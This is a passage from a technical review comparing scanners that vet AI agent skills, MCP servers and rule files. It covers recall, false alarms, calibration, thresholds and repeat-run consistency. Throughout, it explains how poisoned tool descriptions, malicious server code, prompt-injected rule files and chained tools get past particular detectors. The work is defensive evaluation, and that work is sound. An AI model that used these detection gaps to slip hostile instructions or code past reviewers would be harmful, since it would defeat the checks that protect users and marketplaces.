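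Yang and colleagues tried a different fix on skill-vetter, adding two passages to its written procedure. In the first, they told the auditor not to dismiss an attack it had identified just because, for example, the skill contained no code or the harm would come later. In the second, they listed behaviour that does not by itself justify rejection, such as normal authentication or an incomplete description, and told the auditor to base its verdict on evidence in the skill, not on hypothetical misuse.

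They tested the original and revised versions with three models on three collections, running each combination three times. For MalSkillBench and SkillTrustBench, they drew 150 malicious and 150 benign skills they had not used before. They had not used SkillSafetyBench, where skill-vetter's recall had dropped sharply, in the error analysis. The table shows the averages before and after the revision.

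| Collection | Model | Missed attacks | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkillBench | Qwen3.6 | 22.7 → 19.7 | 12.7 → 7.7 | 0.878 → 0.905 |
| MalSkillBench | GPT-5.4 | 10.7 → 6.3 | 66.3 → 8.7 | 0.784 → 0.950 |
| MalSkillBench | DeepSeek-V4 | 20.3 → 14.3 | 19.3 → 5.0 | 0.867 → 0.933 |
| SkillTrustBench | Qwen3.6 | 8.7 → 7.3 | 5.7 → 2.7 | 0.952 → 0.966 |
| SkillTrustBench | GPT-5.4 | 1.3 → 2.0 | 53.0 → 15.0 | 0.846 → 0.946 |
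| SkillTrustBench | DeepSeek-V4 | 5.7 → 6.3 | 5.7 → 2.3 | 0.962 → 0.971 |
| SkillSafetyBench | Qwen3.6 | 109.3 → 114.3 | 1.7 → 0.7 | 0.445 → 0.402 |
| SkillSafetyBench | GPT-5.4 | 52.3 → 32.3 | 7.7 → 1.7 | 0.772 → 0.877 |
| SkillSafetyBench | DeepSeek-V4 | 103.0 → 65.3 | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.496 → 0.723 |

Mean F1 improved in eight of the nine settings. The clearest improvement was for GPT-5.4 on MalSkillBench, where false alarms fell by 87% and missed attacks also fell. This suggests that many of its earlier false alarms came from the standard it applied rather than an inability to understand the skills. But the MalSkillBench and SkillTrustBench skills came from the same collections as those in the error analysis, so the revision may have suited them better than it would suit other skills.

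On SkillSafetyBench, the harder test, the results varied much more. GPT-5.4 missed 20 fewer attacks on average. DeepSeek-V4 missed about 38 fewer, although its misses varied widely between runs (standard deviation 22). Qwen3.6 got worse, missing about 114 of the 154 attacks, and its F1 fell to 0.402. One possible reason is that the passage about dismissed attacks applies only after the auditor has identified an attack, so it cannot help a model that never recognises one. The researchers tested both passages together, so the results do not show how much each contributed.

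Truong-Le and colleagues kept the same model but gave it more evidence, which better instructions alone cannot do. On their 140 test skills, their system had an F1 of 0.70 when the model saw only the skill's contents. Adding records from a sandbox run raised this to 0.85, and adding the findings of fixed rules raised it to 0.89. The sandbox agent refused to carry out dangerous steps, so the system recorded what the skill had asked for as well as what happened. It also checked whether an alarming phrase came from the skill or from the agent's own refusal, which might otherwise have caused a false alarm. But a single run can miss behaviour that the agent never triggers, and Truong-Le and colleagues do not treat a run without suspicious behaviour as proof that a skill is benign.

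## Accuracy on tool descriptions and prompt files

A scanner can read everything in a skill, which arrives as a folder, but it may see much less of an MCP server, which is a running program. When an agent connects, the server sends it a list of tool descriptions and schemas. Some scanners read only this list, while others also read the server's source code. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) explains that a local server runs on the user's own machine, whereas a remote one needs only a web address. Unless the operator of a remote server publishes its code, a scanner can check only the list.

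Scanners also look for different things. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates attacks that hijack an agent through tool descriptions from ordinary web vulnerabilities in a server's code. Code with these vulnerabilities is usually not malicious. For example, a tool might put a file name into a system command without checking it, which lets anyone who can influence the agent's input run their own commands. A server can also have deliberately malicious code behind an innocent description. A scanner that is good at finding one of these problems may be useless for another, so an error rate means little unless you know which problem the test contained.

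### Poisoned descriptions

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Cisco's mcp-scanner, a separate product from the company's skill-scanner. The researchers ran only its pattern rules, without a language model, on the tool lists from 1,907 recorded agent sessions, and scored 1,871 of those sessions. The sessions used real servers, some of which the researchers had tampered with. The scanner flagged 116 of the 731 sessions in which an attack took effect (15.9% recall) and 16.3% of the other 1,140, so it did about as well as flagging sessions at random.

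Of the 82 malicious server versions, 52 changed only what the server did and left the tool list unchanged, so neither this scanner nor any other that reads only the list could catch them. The other 30 did change the list, but the scanner's rules match particular phrases from published attacks, and many of the poisoned descriptions used other words. The reported false-positive rate may be slightly too high, because the 1,140 sessions include some with a tampered server whose attack did not take effect, and a warning about one of those servers would have been correct.

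A scanner that uses a language model can still miss misleading tool text. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes a test of scanners on 120 generated malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. Invariant Labs' mcp-scan, which uses pattern matching and data-flow graphs, caught four of the 120, all with poisoned tool descriptions. It has to start a server to scan it, so malicious startup code runs before the scan finishes. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, running on GPT-4o, caught all ten servers with malicious startup code but only four of the ten with misleading tool names, descriptions or schemas. A newer model might do better on misleading text. The test included no benign servers, so it could not measure false alarms.

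*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) reports an apparently far better result. Its tool, mcp-sec-audit, searches Python code and tool descriptions for words and patterns that suggest risky capabilities, such as writing files or running commands. On MCPTox, a benchmark of tool-poisoning attacks on 45 real servers, it detected 367 of 491 samples, or 74.7%.

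The paper also gives a detection rate of 100%, but only for samples in which "capability indicators are present". The other 124 samples had no explicit indicators. The 100% therefore shows that the tool finds its keywords when a sample contains them. For someone choosing a scanner, the relevant figure is 74.7%, the share of poisoned descriptions the tool catches.

Even the 74.7% figure overstates how well mcp-sec-audit detects malice, because the scanner looks for capabilities. Its most common finding was that a tool could write files, which is also true of many benign tools. Only 283 of its 663 findings concerned attempts to manipulate the agent, so at most 58% of the samples can have produced a warning of that kind. The scanner rated 92.3% of the samples low risk and the rest medium. Its developers suggest rejecting new code when the risk level is critical, which would have let every poisoned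 sample through. They did not test any benign servers.

mcp-sec-audit was tested on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. When it read the code and descriptions, it flagged both Python servers and none of the seven written in JavaScript, which it could not analyse. When it ran the servers in a sandbox, it flagged all nine. But five of the JavaScript servers got the same score, 60.7 out of 100, despite flaws as different as hidden prompts and outdated software packages. The score may reflect something that JavaScript servers ordinarily do when they run. Testing a few harmless JavaScript servers would have shown whether it does.

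Other detectors fail by flagging too much. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) reports that PromptLocate, which looks for prompt injection, flagged every benign tool description in the experiment. The paper explains that even honest descriptions contain text that reads like an instruction.

*Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) supports this explanation. It found no single feature that marks a description as harmful and concluded that the judgment depends on the context of the whole description. Classifiers trained on labelled descriptions, including the small language model BERT, did well in its tests. These results may not carry over to a new marketplace, because trained classifiers for skills also did well until they were tested on skills from unfamiliar collections.

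### Exploitable server code

In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested scanners on one family of flaws, in which outside input reaches a dangerous operation without adequate checks. They collected 130 servers with known flaws of this kind and 130 in which two security experts had found none. They ran two existing scanners and their own, VIPER-MCP, all three using GPT-5.4.

| Scanner | Vulnerable servers flagged (of 130) | Benign servers flagged (of 130) | Recall | FPR |
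|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCPSafetyScanner | 47 | 56 | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Cisco mcp-scanner | 35 | 32 | 26.9% | 24.6% |
| VIPER-MCP | 120 | 0 | 92.3% | 0% |

MCPSafetyScanner, which uses several LLM agents to probe a running server, flagged benign servers more often than vulnerable ones. Cisco's scanner did barely better than chance.

Sun and colleagues attribute many of these errors to scanners treating powerful tools as dangerous. MCPSafetyScanner often treated a server's ability to read files or start processes as evidence of compromise. Cisco's language model classified tools by their descriptions, so it labeled powerful but legitimate tools unsafe. It also missed real flaws in the code that passes a parameter to a dangerous operation, because a description does not show that code. The skill scanners similarly blocked harmless skills for using a password or key.

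VIPER-MCP reads the code and then tries to trigger each suspected flaw on a running server. Its lead comes partly from the test set, because it had discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers itself. If it caught all of those again, it caught 53 of the other 63, or 84%, still far ahead of the other two scanners. Cisco's scanner looks for suspicious descriptions as well as other risks, but the test included no poisoned descriptions, so the scanner's low recall doesn't show how well it finds them.

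Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, compared four detectors with their own system, SCAN-MCP, on 100 servers. They drew the sample at random from 10,121 servers, keeping the same mix of marketplaces and programming languages. They counted a report as confirmed only if an analyst could reproduce the harmful effect in an isolated virtual machine.

| Detector | Reports | Confirmed | Precision |
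|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep (fixed rules for source code) | 141 | 27 | 19.1% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 191 | 70 | 36.6% |
| Cisco mcp-scanner | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A language model given the raw code | 126 | 64 | 50.8% |
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 82.7% |

Semgrep flagged dangerous functions that were unreachable or safely restricted, and AI-Infra-Guard reported ordinary error messages as leaks. Some unconfirmed reports may still be correct. For example, analysts could not reproduce an effect that depended on a login or storage service they lacked.

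SCAN-MCP also looks for flaws that involve a chain of tools. For example, if one tool can write a file and another can run it, an attacker who can use both can get around restrictions that each tool enforces separately. Zha and colleagues confirmed 19 of the 20 chains that SCAN-MCP reported. They could not reproduce the effect of any of the 19 using only the last tool in the chain. Semgrep, AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's scanner reported no chains because, as configured, they examined each tool separately.

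### Precision without recall

SCAN-MCP caught at most 71% of the flaws in single tools across the 100 servers that Zha and colleagues studied. It found 105 confirmed flaws of this kind, and AI-Infra-Guard found another 43 that SCAN-MCP had missed, so the servers contained at least 148. Zha and colleagues did not measure overall recall, because nobody knows how many flaws the servers contain.

The researchers also ran SCAN-MCP without the filters that discard poorly supported reports. Reports rose from 150 to 519 and confirmed flaws from 124 to 168. The filters had removed 325 reports that nobody could confirm, but also 44 real flaws. That may suit a busy reviewer, but the 82.7% precision with the filters on doesn't measure how many real flaws they discard.

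Li and Gao's own scanner, MCPInspect, flagged 377 servers from the catalogue mcp.so as vulnerable. Li and Gao read the code of 41 of these, chosen at random, and found 4 false alarms, which gives a precision of 90.24%. Because the sample was small, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 96%.

Nobody checked the servers that MCPInspect passed, so its recall is unknown. The 377 servers it flagged were 4.44% of the total that Li and Gao used for mcp.so, which leaves about 8,100 unflagged. If 1% of those were vulnerable, MCPInspect would have missed about 81 vulnerable servers and caught about 340, for a recall of 81%. If 10% were vulnerable, recall would be only 30%, with the same precision of 90.24%.

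MCPInspect finds code flaws with the rules of Semgrep, which had a precision of 19.1% in Zha and colleagues' test. Part of the improvement may be real, because MCPInspect checks whether a suspected flaw is in the code of a tool that the agent can call. But Li and Gao also used an easier standard, accepting a flaw if they could see in the code that a tool's input reached a dangerous operation unchecked, without having to make the attack work. They also counted servers, while Zha and colleagues counted individual reports.

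MCPInspect checks descriptions separately, using lists of suspicious phrases and attention-grabbing labels. It flagged 18 servers across four catalogues. Li and Gao found that most were demonstrations of attacks, but five had descriptions instructing the model to call another tool, and their developers apparently didn't realise the risk. The small number of flagged servers could mean either that poisoned descriptions were rare in these catalogues or that the phrase lists missed them.

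### Malicious code and the many results for one scanner

*MalTool* (2026) covers servers whose code is deliberately malicious. The researchers added harmful functions to 5,727 working tools and collected another 4,846 real tools from 1,147 code repositories as benign examples. On average across 13 kinds of harm, Cisco's mcp-scanner, AI-Infra-Guard and Ant Group's MCPScan each caught about 37% of the malicious tools, while VirusTotal caught almost none.

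The rates for each category of tool imply that Cisco's scanner wrongly flagged 7 of the 1,147 benign repositories (0.6%), AI-Infra-Guard 432 (38%) and MCPScan 414 (36%). AI-Infra-Guard and MCPScan therefore flagged benign repositories about as often as malicious tools. Two researchers inspected 200 of the benign tools that at least one detector had flagged and found no explicit malicious behaviour in any of them.

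Recall also varied widely between types of attack, which the average doesn't show. Cisco's scanner caught at least 80% of the tools that leaked data or downloaded programs, but no more than 10% of those that encrypted files or hijacked the computer's processors.

Together with the other studies, this gives four very different results for one product.

| Study | How Cisco's mcp-scanner ran | What it had to find | Recall | FPR |
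|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues | Pattern rules on tool lists | Tampered servers | 15.9% | 16.3% |
| Sun and colleagues | Language model judging descriptions | Exploitable code | 26.9% | 24.6% |
| *MalTool* | Language model analysing code and descriptions | Malicious code | About 37% | 0.6% |
| Zha and colleagues | Comparison of code with descriptions | Exploitable code | Unknown (0 of 2 reports confirmed) | Unknown |

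The scanner had its lowest false-positive rate in the only test that measured that rate when it read code. This fits Sun and colleagues' explanation, since code can show that a powerful tool does only what its description promises. But the table cannot prove that explanation, because the studies used different benign examples and probably different versions of the scanner. Still, a marketplace that advertises a scan by this product tells users very little unless it also states what the scanner read.

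### Rule files and other prompts

Few studies test scanners on prompt files that come without a skill or a server. One of them, *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026), tested five prompt-injection detectors on rule files, which are instruction files for coding agents, like the AGENTS.md files described earlier. The test set contained 100 benign files and a malicious copy of each, made by inserting a harmful instruction. No detector caught the attack reliably at a usable false-positive rate. One missed more than a fifth of the malicious files and still raised too many false alarms to be practical.

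According to the researchers, one detector, PromptArmor, raised many false alarms because rule files, like skills, consist of instructions. All 100 malicious files came from the same attack generator, so the detectors might do better or worse on other attacks.

*CatchBench* (2026) includes a related test on 1,187 agent configurations, where the task is to detect when an agent declares more capabilities than it needs. On the 1,182 configurations that both could judge, a language model had an F1 of 0.695 and a set of fixed rules had 0.648. The rules caught 91% of the excess capabilities, which together with their F1 implies that about half of their flags were wrong. The labels came from agreement between other language models, so the scores partly measure agreement with those models. In one of the collections, a rule based only on the order in which capabilities were listed got a perfect score,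 because the labels happened to follow that order.

Excess permissions are also a different problem from a malicious prompt. Scanners built for MCP servers cannot check prompt files either because, as King and colleagues point out, a poisoned CLAUDE.md file comes with no server to inspect. Hardly any published evidence shows how often scanners are right about the standalone prompts that people copy from public libraries.

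## Confidence scores, thresholds and repeat runs

Many scanners report a number as well as a verdict, such as a risk score out of 100 or a probability that the skill is malicious. Readers can safely treat a score of 90 as a 90% chance that the skill is malicious only if someone has checked the scanner's scores against known outcomes.

### What calibration measures

Under the standard definition, given in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a scanner is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, nine out of ten verdicts that it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group predictions with similar confidence, calculate the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share that were correct, and average the gaps, giving larger groups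 more weight.

Suppose a scanner gives 100 verdicts. It is 95% confident in 60 of them, and 48 of those (80%) are correct. It is 70% confident in the other 40, and 28 of those (70%) are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. The stated confidence is off by 9 percentage points on average, and all of that error comes from the 60 verdicts with 95% confidence.

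A score can be well calibrated and still not be useful. If 10% of skills are malicious, a scanner that gives every skill a 10% probability of malice is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell a user which skills to avoid. Conversely, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that several language models' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones well but had a high ECE. Those tests covered general question answering and classification, not scanning. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged, but would make a well-calibrated scanner poorly calibrated because calibration depends on the actual values.

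### Why a risk score out of 100 is not a probability

SkillSpector adds 25 points for a high-severity finding and 50 for a critical one. The published formula does not base those points on how often skills with such findings turn out to be malicious. The points also add up when findings overlap. In the parcel tracker example, one ordinary login produced three findings and 110.5 points, although all three described the same harmless step. The score is not a probability that a skill is malicious, because it doesn't account for that overlap or for how common malicious skills are in the marketplace.

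AI-Infra-Guard's score instead starts at 100 and falls with each finding, but a safety score of 60 still doesn't mean a 60% chance of safety. Skill-scanner reports severities but no total score. *LatentTriad* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats these severities as ordinal, meaning that "critical" is worse than "high" by an unknown amount. Verbal labels have the same limitation. When ClawHub (2026) publishes a verdict of "benign" with "high" confidence, the label means little unless the reader knows how often such verdicts have been right.

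Anyone with enough labelled skills could convert a risk score into a probability by grouping skills with similar scores and calculating the proportion of malicious ones in each group. The conversion is useful only if malicious skills tend to get higher scores. Huang and colleagues ran SkillSpector's fixed rules on the main text of skills, without their scripts, and found an AUROC of 0.618 in their main test. On skills from other sources, the AUROC was 0.433, worse than chance. No conversion could have made those scores useful, though the scanner might do better with the scripts included.

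### Good rankings and poor thresholds

SkillScreen, the small language model that Huang and colleagues trained to detect malicious skills, does produce a probability. They tested it on MaliciousSkillBench, the combined collection described earlier. In the main test, the 1,500 malicious skills came from structural families absent from the training data, but the 447 benign skills came from the same sources as the benign training skills. The researchers trained SkillScreen five times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

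They compared it with two other trained classifiers and several general-purpose models. ModernBERT-large is another small language model, which they trained on the same skills. The general-purpose models, or "prompted judges", received a written definition of a malicious skill and returned a yes-or-no verdict and a probability. The last column of the table shows how many benign skills each detector would flag if its threshold were low enough to catch 99% of the malicious ones.

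| Detector | Recall at default threshold | FPR at default threshold | AUROC | FPR at 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillScreen | 95.6% | 3.3% | 0.992 | 22.6% |
| ModernBERT-large | 96.0% | 4.1% | 0.990 | 30.4% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 94.6% | 8.9% | 0.977 | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.1% | 0.7% | 0.950 | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.5 with eight examples | 87.9% | 2.5% | 0.958 | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 71.1% | 1.3% | 0.953 | 86.8% |
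| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.9% | 2.9% | 0.862 | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.3% | 2.5% | 0.862 | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 68.1% | 28.0% | 0.707 | 96.6% |
| TypeSafe Jev 1.13 (commercial classifier) | 33.8% | 0.2% | 0.841 | 100.0% |
| SkillScreen's base model, untrained on skills | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.678 | 95.5% |
| SkillSpector, rules | 10.5% | 0.7% | 0.618 | 100.0% |

GPT-5.5 usually ranked malicious skills above benign ones (AUROC 0.950), but it missed 419 malicious skills at the default probability threshold of 0.5. Catching nearly every attack would require a lower threshold.

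Lowering the threshold helps only up to a point. To match SkillScreen's 95.6% recall, GPT-5.5 would have to flag 34.7% of benign skills, and to reach 99% it would have to flag 91.1%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the coarseness of the scores. Each judge used only 13 to 60 distinct probability values across the whole test, so many skills had identical scores and no threshold could separate them. A threshold low enough to flag 99% of malicious skills also flagged about 87 to 100% of benign ones, depending on the judge.

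SkillScreen's score is continuous, so an operator can set the threshold more precisely. Reaching 99% recall required a threshold between 0.008 and 0.018 before any calibration. An operator using that setting would send a skill to human review even if SkillScreen gave it only a 2% chance of being malicious. Raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 reduced the false-positive rate from 19–30% to below 3%, while recall stayed above 93% in all five versions. Most of the false alarms at the lower threshold therefore come from trying to catch the last few per cent of attacks.

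Those last few per cent also make the 22.6% figure uncertain. A recall of 99% allows only 15 misses among 1,500 malicious skills, so a few low-scoring ones determine the threshold. The 95% interval for SkillScreen's false-positive rate runs from 13.5% to 37.0%. Chance could explain its lead over ModernBERT-large in this test, but its lead over the judges is too large to be chance.

SkillScreen still had one advantage over the judges, because it had trained on benign skills from the same sources. The judges also answered only once per skill, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated answers, or the probabilities the models assign to each possible word, would give finer scores. Finer scores would not solve the problem of malicious skills with nothing clearly malicious in SKILL.md, which include several of the 42 that all five versions of SkillScreen missed. If the harmful part is in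 a script, a detector that reads only SKILL.md has to flag skills whose text looks harmless to reach 99% recall.

A judge's yes-or-no verdict can conflict with the probability it gives. This happened on 242 of the 1,947 test skills (12%) for Grok 4.3 and on 10 for GPT-5.4 mini. The researchers always used the probability, so a marketplace that used the verdict would have made different decisions about those skills.

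When the researchers kept only the SkillScreen warnings that GPT-5.5 confirmed, the false-positive rate fell to 0.6%, but recall fell to 71.8%, slightly below GPT-5.5's recall when used alone. GPT-5.5 can filter out false alarms, but it also rejects correct warnings about almost every attack that it would have missed by itself.

### Thresholds on unfamiliar skills

An operator has to choose a threshold before seeing new skills, so Huang and colleagues chose each classifier's threshold on separate validation data and kept it fixed when scoring the test skills. They did this for the main test and for a harder one on the three collections that Wang and colleagues had held out from training. The ranges cover the five versions of each classifier.

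| Classifier and test | Benign skills flagged in validation | Benign skills flagged in the test | Recall in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillScreen, familiar benign sources | 20–28% | 20–24% | 98.7–99.1% |
| SkillScreen, unfamiliar sources | 8–11% | 56–64% | 98.9–99.6% |
| ModernBERT-large, familiar benign sources | 21–33% | 25–38% | 98.5–99.1% |
| ModernBERT-large, unfamiliar sources | 8–36% | 62–84% | 94.9–99.9% |

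The false-positive rate in validation predicted the test rate well for familiar sources but was several times too low for unfamiliar ones. SkillScreen still caught nearly every attack from the unfamiliar sources. However, even with the ideal threshold, which an operator could find only by knowing the correct labels, it would have flagged 50.5% of benign skills from those sources to reach 99% recall.

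Yang and colleagues collected 85,130 skills from ClawHub. At the average rates for its frozen thresholds, SkillScreen would send about 18,000 of them to human reviewers if they resembled the familiar skills, and about 50,000 if they resembled the unfamiliar ones.

In SkillFortifyBench, one of the unfamiliar collections, a program generated benign and malicious skills from the same template, changing only the commands. SkillScreen flagged all 90 benign skills along with all 90 malicious ones. One benign skill only displayed the computer's free disk space and system version, yet every version of SkillScreen gave it a score above 0.999. GPT-5.5 gave it 0.01 and flagged none of the 90 benign skills. SkillScreen had apparently learned to recognise the style of skills in its training data and could not tell these skills apart by their commands.

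This also made its calibration worse. Huang and colleagues fitted a curve on the validation set to convert SkillScreen's raw scores into better probabilities. In the main test, this reduced the ECE from 0.029–0.037 to 0.009–0.022, so the probabilities were off by 1 or 2 percentage points on average. When they split skills from every source at random between training and testing, the ECE was lower, at 0.006–0.009. The curve, which was fitted to old skills, did not help on the unfamiliar sources, where the ECE was 0.12–0.16 before the conversion and 0.14–0.16 after it.

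The validation set did not reveal the problem because 165 of its 169 benign skills came from a single collection, SkillTrustBench. Huang and colleagues recommend training on benign skills from more sources. A marketplace can at least detect the problem easily by running the scanner on a random sample of its skills. If malicious skills are rare, nearly every skill in the sample is benign, so the share flagged is close to the scanner's false-positive rate.

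Like SkillScreen, the detector LatentTriad does worse on skills from new sources. It checks a language model's internal activity for signs of danger as the model processes a skill. Yu and colleagues, who built it, tested it with seven models on 5,830 skills, half of them malicious, from five sources. Its average F1 was 93.9% when it had trained on other skills from the same sources, but 73.2% when they withheld the tested source from training. Flagging every skill would have given an F1 of 66.7%.

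In the same withheld-source test, a simpler classifier that used only the skill's text had a lower F1 than LatentTriad (58.7%) but a higher AUROC (0.881, against 0.803). It ranked unfamiliar skills better but had a less suitable threshold. A buyer comparing the two by F1 could therefore reject the classifier that ranks better because of a threshold that might be easy to change.

Huang and colleagues also trained a version of SkillScreen that reads a skill's supporting files. It caught 99.0% of malicious packages with a false-positive rate of 0.33%, far better than the version that reads only SKILL.md. But all 811 test packages came from SkillTrustBench, which had also supplied the training packages, so the result doesn't show whether the advantage would hold for packages from a new source.

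### Precision when malicious skills are rare

Most test collections contain far more malicious skills than a marketplace does. If r is a scanner's recall, f its false-positive rate and b the base rate, then:

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Precision is the share of flagged skills that are malicious. In the test by Yang and colleagues, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 had a recall of 93.0% and a false-positive rate of 6.3%. At a base rate of 1%, malicious skills that are flagged would make up 0.93% of all skills, and benign skills that are flagged would make up 6.24%. Precision would therefore be 0.0093 / (0.0093 + 0.0624), or about 13%. The table shows precision at other base rates, using the same recall and false-positive rate.

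| Share of skills that are malicious | Flagged skills that are malicious (precision) | Passed skills that are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, as in the test | 96% | 10% |
| 10% | 62% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 13% | 0.08% |
| 0.16% | 2.3% | 0.01% |

The 0.16% in the last row is a lower bound, because it counts only the 157 of 98,380 skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious. Adding the roughly 80 attacks they probably missed would raise the base rate to 0.24% and precision to 3.4%, so about 29 out of 30 warnings would still be false.

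At a base rate of 0.16%, a scanner with 93% recall would need a false-positive rate of about 0.15% for half its warnings to be correct. Yang and colleagues' test, with 591 benign skills, is too small to confirm a rate that low. A scanner that raised no false alarms on those skills could still plausibly have a false-positive rate as high as 0.5%, which would reduce its precision to 23%.

The right-hand column is more reassuring. At the lowest base rate, a random skill has about a 1 in 600 chance of being malicious, but the chance falls to about 1 in 8,000 if the scanner has passed it. The second figure assumes that the scanner catches 93% of real attacks. The same scanner and model caught only about 29% on SkillSafetyBench, so a clean report may lower the risk much less.

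The best threshold therefore depends on what happens after a warning. Huang and colleagues used their main test results to calculate what precision would be if 1% of skills were malicious. SkillScreen would have a precision of 4.5% at the threshold for 99% recall and 22.6% at its default threshold. GPT-5.5 would have a precision of 52.0%, but it missed more than a quarter of the attacks. Its precision could also easily be quite different, because the estimate is based on only three false alarms among 447 benign skills. A marketplace with human reviewers might accept a precision of 4.5% to catch nearly every attack, but at that precision, one that blocks flagged skills automatically would block about 21 benign skills for every malicious one.

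Even a well-calibrated probability becomes wrong when the base rate changes. In SkillScreen's main test, 77% of skills were malicious, or odds of about 3.4 to 1. A calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, so the evidence in the skill multiplied the odds by about 2.7. In a marketplace where 1% of skills are malicious, the odds start at 1 to 99, so the same evidence would raise the chance that a skill is malicious to only about 2.6%, even if the skills were otherwise just like those in the test.

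A scanner's confidence is also hard to study when attacks are rare. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) tested an LLM judge that reviews an agent's actions as it works, rather than an extension before installation. For each tool call, the judge output a verdict on whether the action fitted the user's request, along with a confidence score. Over 367 decisions, it blocked 6% of legitimate calls and missed the only attack. Almost none of the calls it flagged with high confidence were attacks, so its confidence was poorly calibrated.

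The judge's AUROC was 0.63. Because the test included only one attack, this means the judge rated that call as more suspicious than about 63% of the legitimate ones. A different attack could have given a very different figure, so Shaw warns that the analysis is underpowered. The 6% figure is more reliable because it comes from hundreds of legitimate calls. Shaw advises deciding how many false alarms are acceptable and setting the threshold accordingly, because comparing judges at their default settings mostly measures where their developers put the threshold.

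### The same skill scanned three times

Fixed rules give the same result on every run, but a scanner that uses an LLM may not. A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, and its "temperature" setting controls how much. Even at temperature zero, small numerical differences can change the output, for instance when a server processes different requests together. Yang and colleagues cite measurements in which skill-scanner changed its verdict on 14% of skills over five runs at temperature zero.

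They ran the four designs that use an LLM three times on all seven of their test collections, with Qwen3.6 and unchanged settings. F1 was mostly stable, with a standard deviation (the spread of the three results around their average) of at most 0.02 in 23 of the 28 combinations of scanner and collection. Individual verdicts were much less stable. The table shows how many skills did not get the same verdict in all three runs. The last column combines the seven collections and is approximate.

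| Scanner with Qwen3.6 | F1 on Liu and colleagues' skills | Verdict changed, Liu and colleagues' skills | Verdict changed, MalSkillBench wild skills | Verdict changed, all seven collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner | 0.899 ± 0.010 | 16.3% | 2.4% | 5% |
| skill-vetter | 0.888 ± 0.020 | 33.3% | 10.2% | 9% |
| SkillSpector | 0.654 ± 0.027 | 57.4% | 42.2% | 27% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 0.729 ± 0.061 | 64.3% | 31.9% | 25% |

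F1 can stay the same while verdicts change because it depends on how many skills the scanner gets right and wrong, not on which ones. For example, a scanner that misses a different three of nine malicious skills in each of three runs has a recall of 67% every time, yet all nine skills get inconsistent verdicts. A researcher comparing average scores would miss the changing verdicts that each skill's developer would see.

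AI-Infra-Guard's result on Liu and colleagues' skills is close to what guessing would produce. A program that flagged each skill at random with 69% probability would change its verdict on about 64% of skills over three runs. Its F1 would be about 0.71, because 95 of the 129 skills are malicious, and AI-Infra-Guard averaged 0.729. AI-Infra-Guard was probably not guessing, since in the main test it flagged 69 of the 95 malicious skills (73%) and 10 of the 34 benign ones (29%). But when most of the skills in a collection are malicious, an F1 above 0.7 is weak evidence that a scanner can tell them from benign ones.

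This collection may also exaggerate the problem. Its benign skills are unusually hard to judge because all of them were once labeled malicious. Many of its malicious skills probably share a template, so a scanner that is inconsistent on that template can change its verdict on dozens of skills at once. On the other five collections, which consist of constructed attacks and ordinary benign skills, AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict on 11% to 24% of skills, and skill-scanner on 1% to 6%.

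The block rules probably explain part of the difference between scanners. Skill-scanner's LLM cannot overturn a block made by the fixed rules, so those verdicts never change. In AI-Infra-Guard, a single high-severity finding that appears in one run but not the next is enough to reverse the decision. SkillSpector's reviewing model discards any finding it rates below 0.6 confidence, so a small change in confidence can remove 25 or 50 points from the total.

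Single runs also make comparisons less certain. Yang and colleagues ran each scanner once with each model in their main test. AI-Infra-Guard's F1 on Liu and colleagues' skills was 0.793 in that test, noticeably above its three-run average. Small differences between scanners on one collection may therefore be due to chance.

An operator could scan each skill three times and take the majority verdict. With Qwen3.6, scanning ClawHub's 85,130 skills with AI-Infra-Guard would then cost about $1,200 instead of $400. Yang and colleagues did not test this, but if the runs are independent, voting would raise the chance of flagging a malicious skill from 70% to 78% for a skill that the scanner flags in 70% of single runs, and lower it from 30% to 22% for one that it flags in 30%. Voting therefore makes verdicts more consistent, but it also makes the scanner more likely to miss the attacks that it already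 misses in most runs.

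## What scanners report in public marketplaces

Marketplaces publish many of their scan results, so researchers can count how often each scanner flags a live skill and how often scanners agree. These counts cover far more real skills than any labelled test, but they don't measure accuracy unless somebody also checks the skills. A scanner that flags 40% of a marketplace might be right every time or hardly ever, and two scanners that agree may be making the same mistake.

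The counts also leave out skills that have already disappeared. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), which classed 26.1% of skills as potentially risky, 17.3% of the skills had disappeared before the analysis. The researchers suspect that a disproportionate number of these were malicious. If so, a snapshot understates how many attacks reach users.

### How many skills scanners flag

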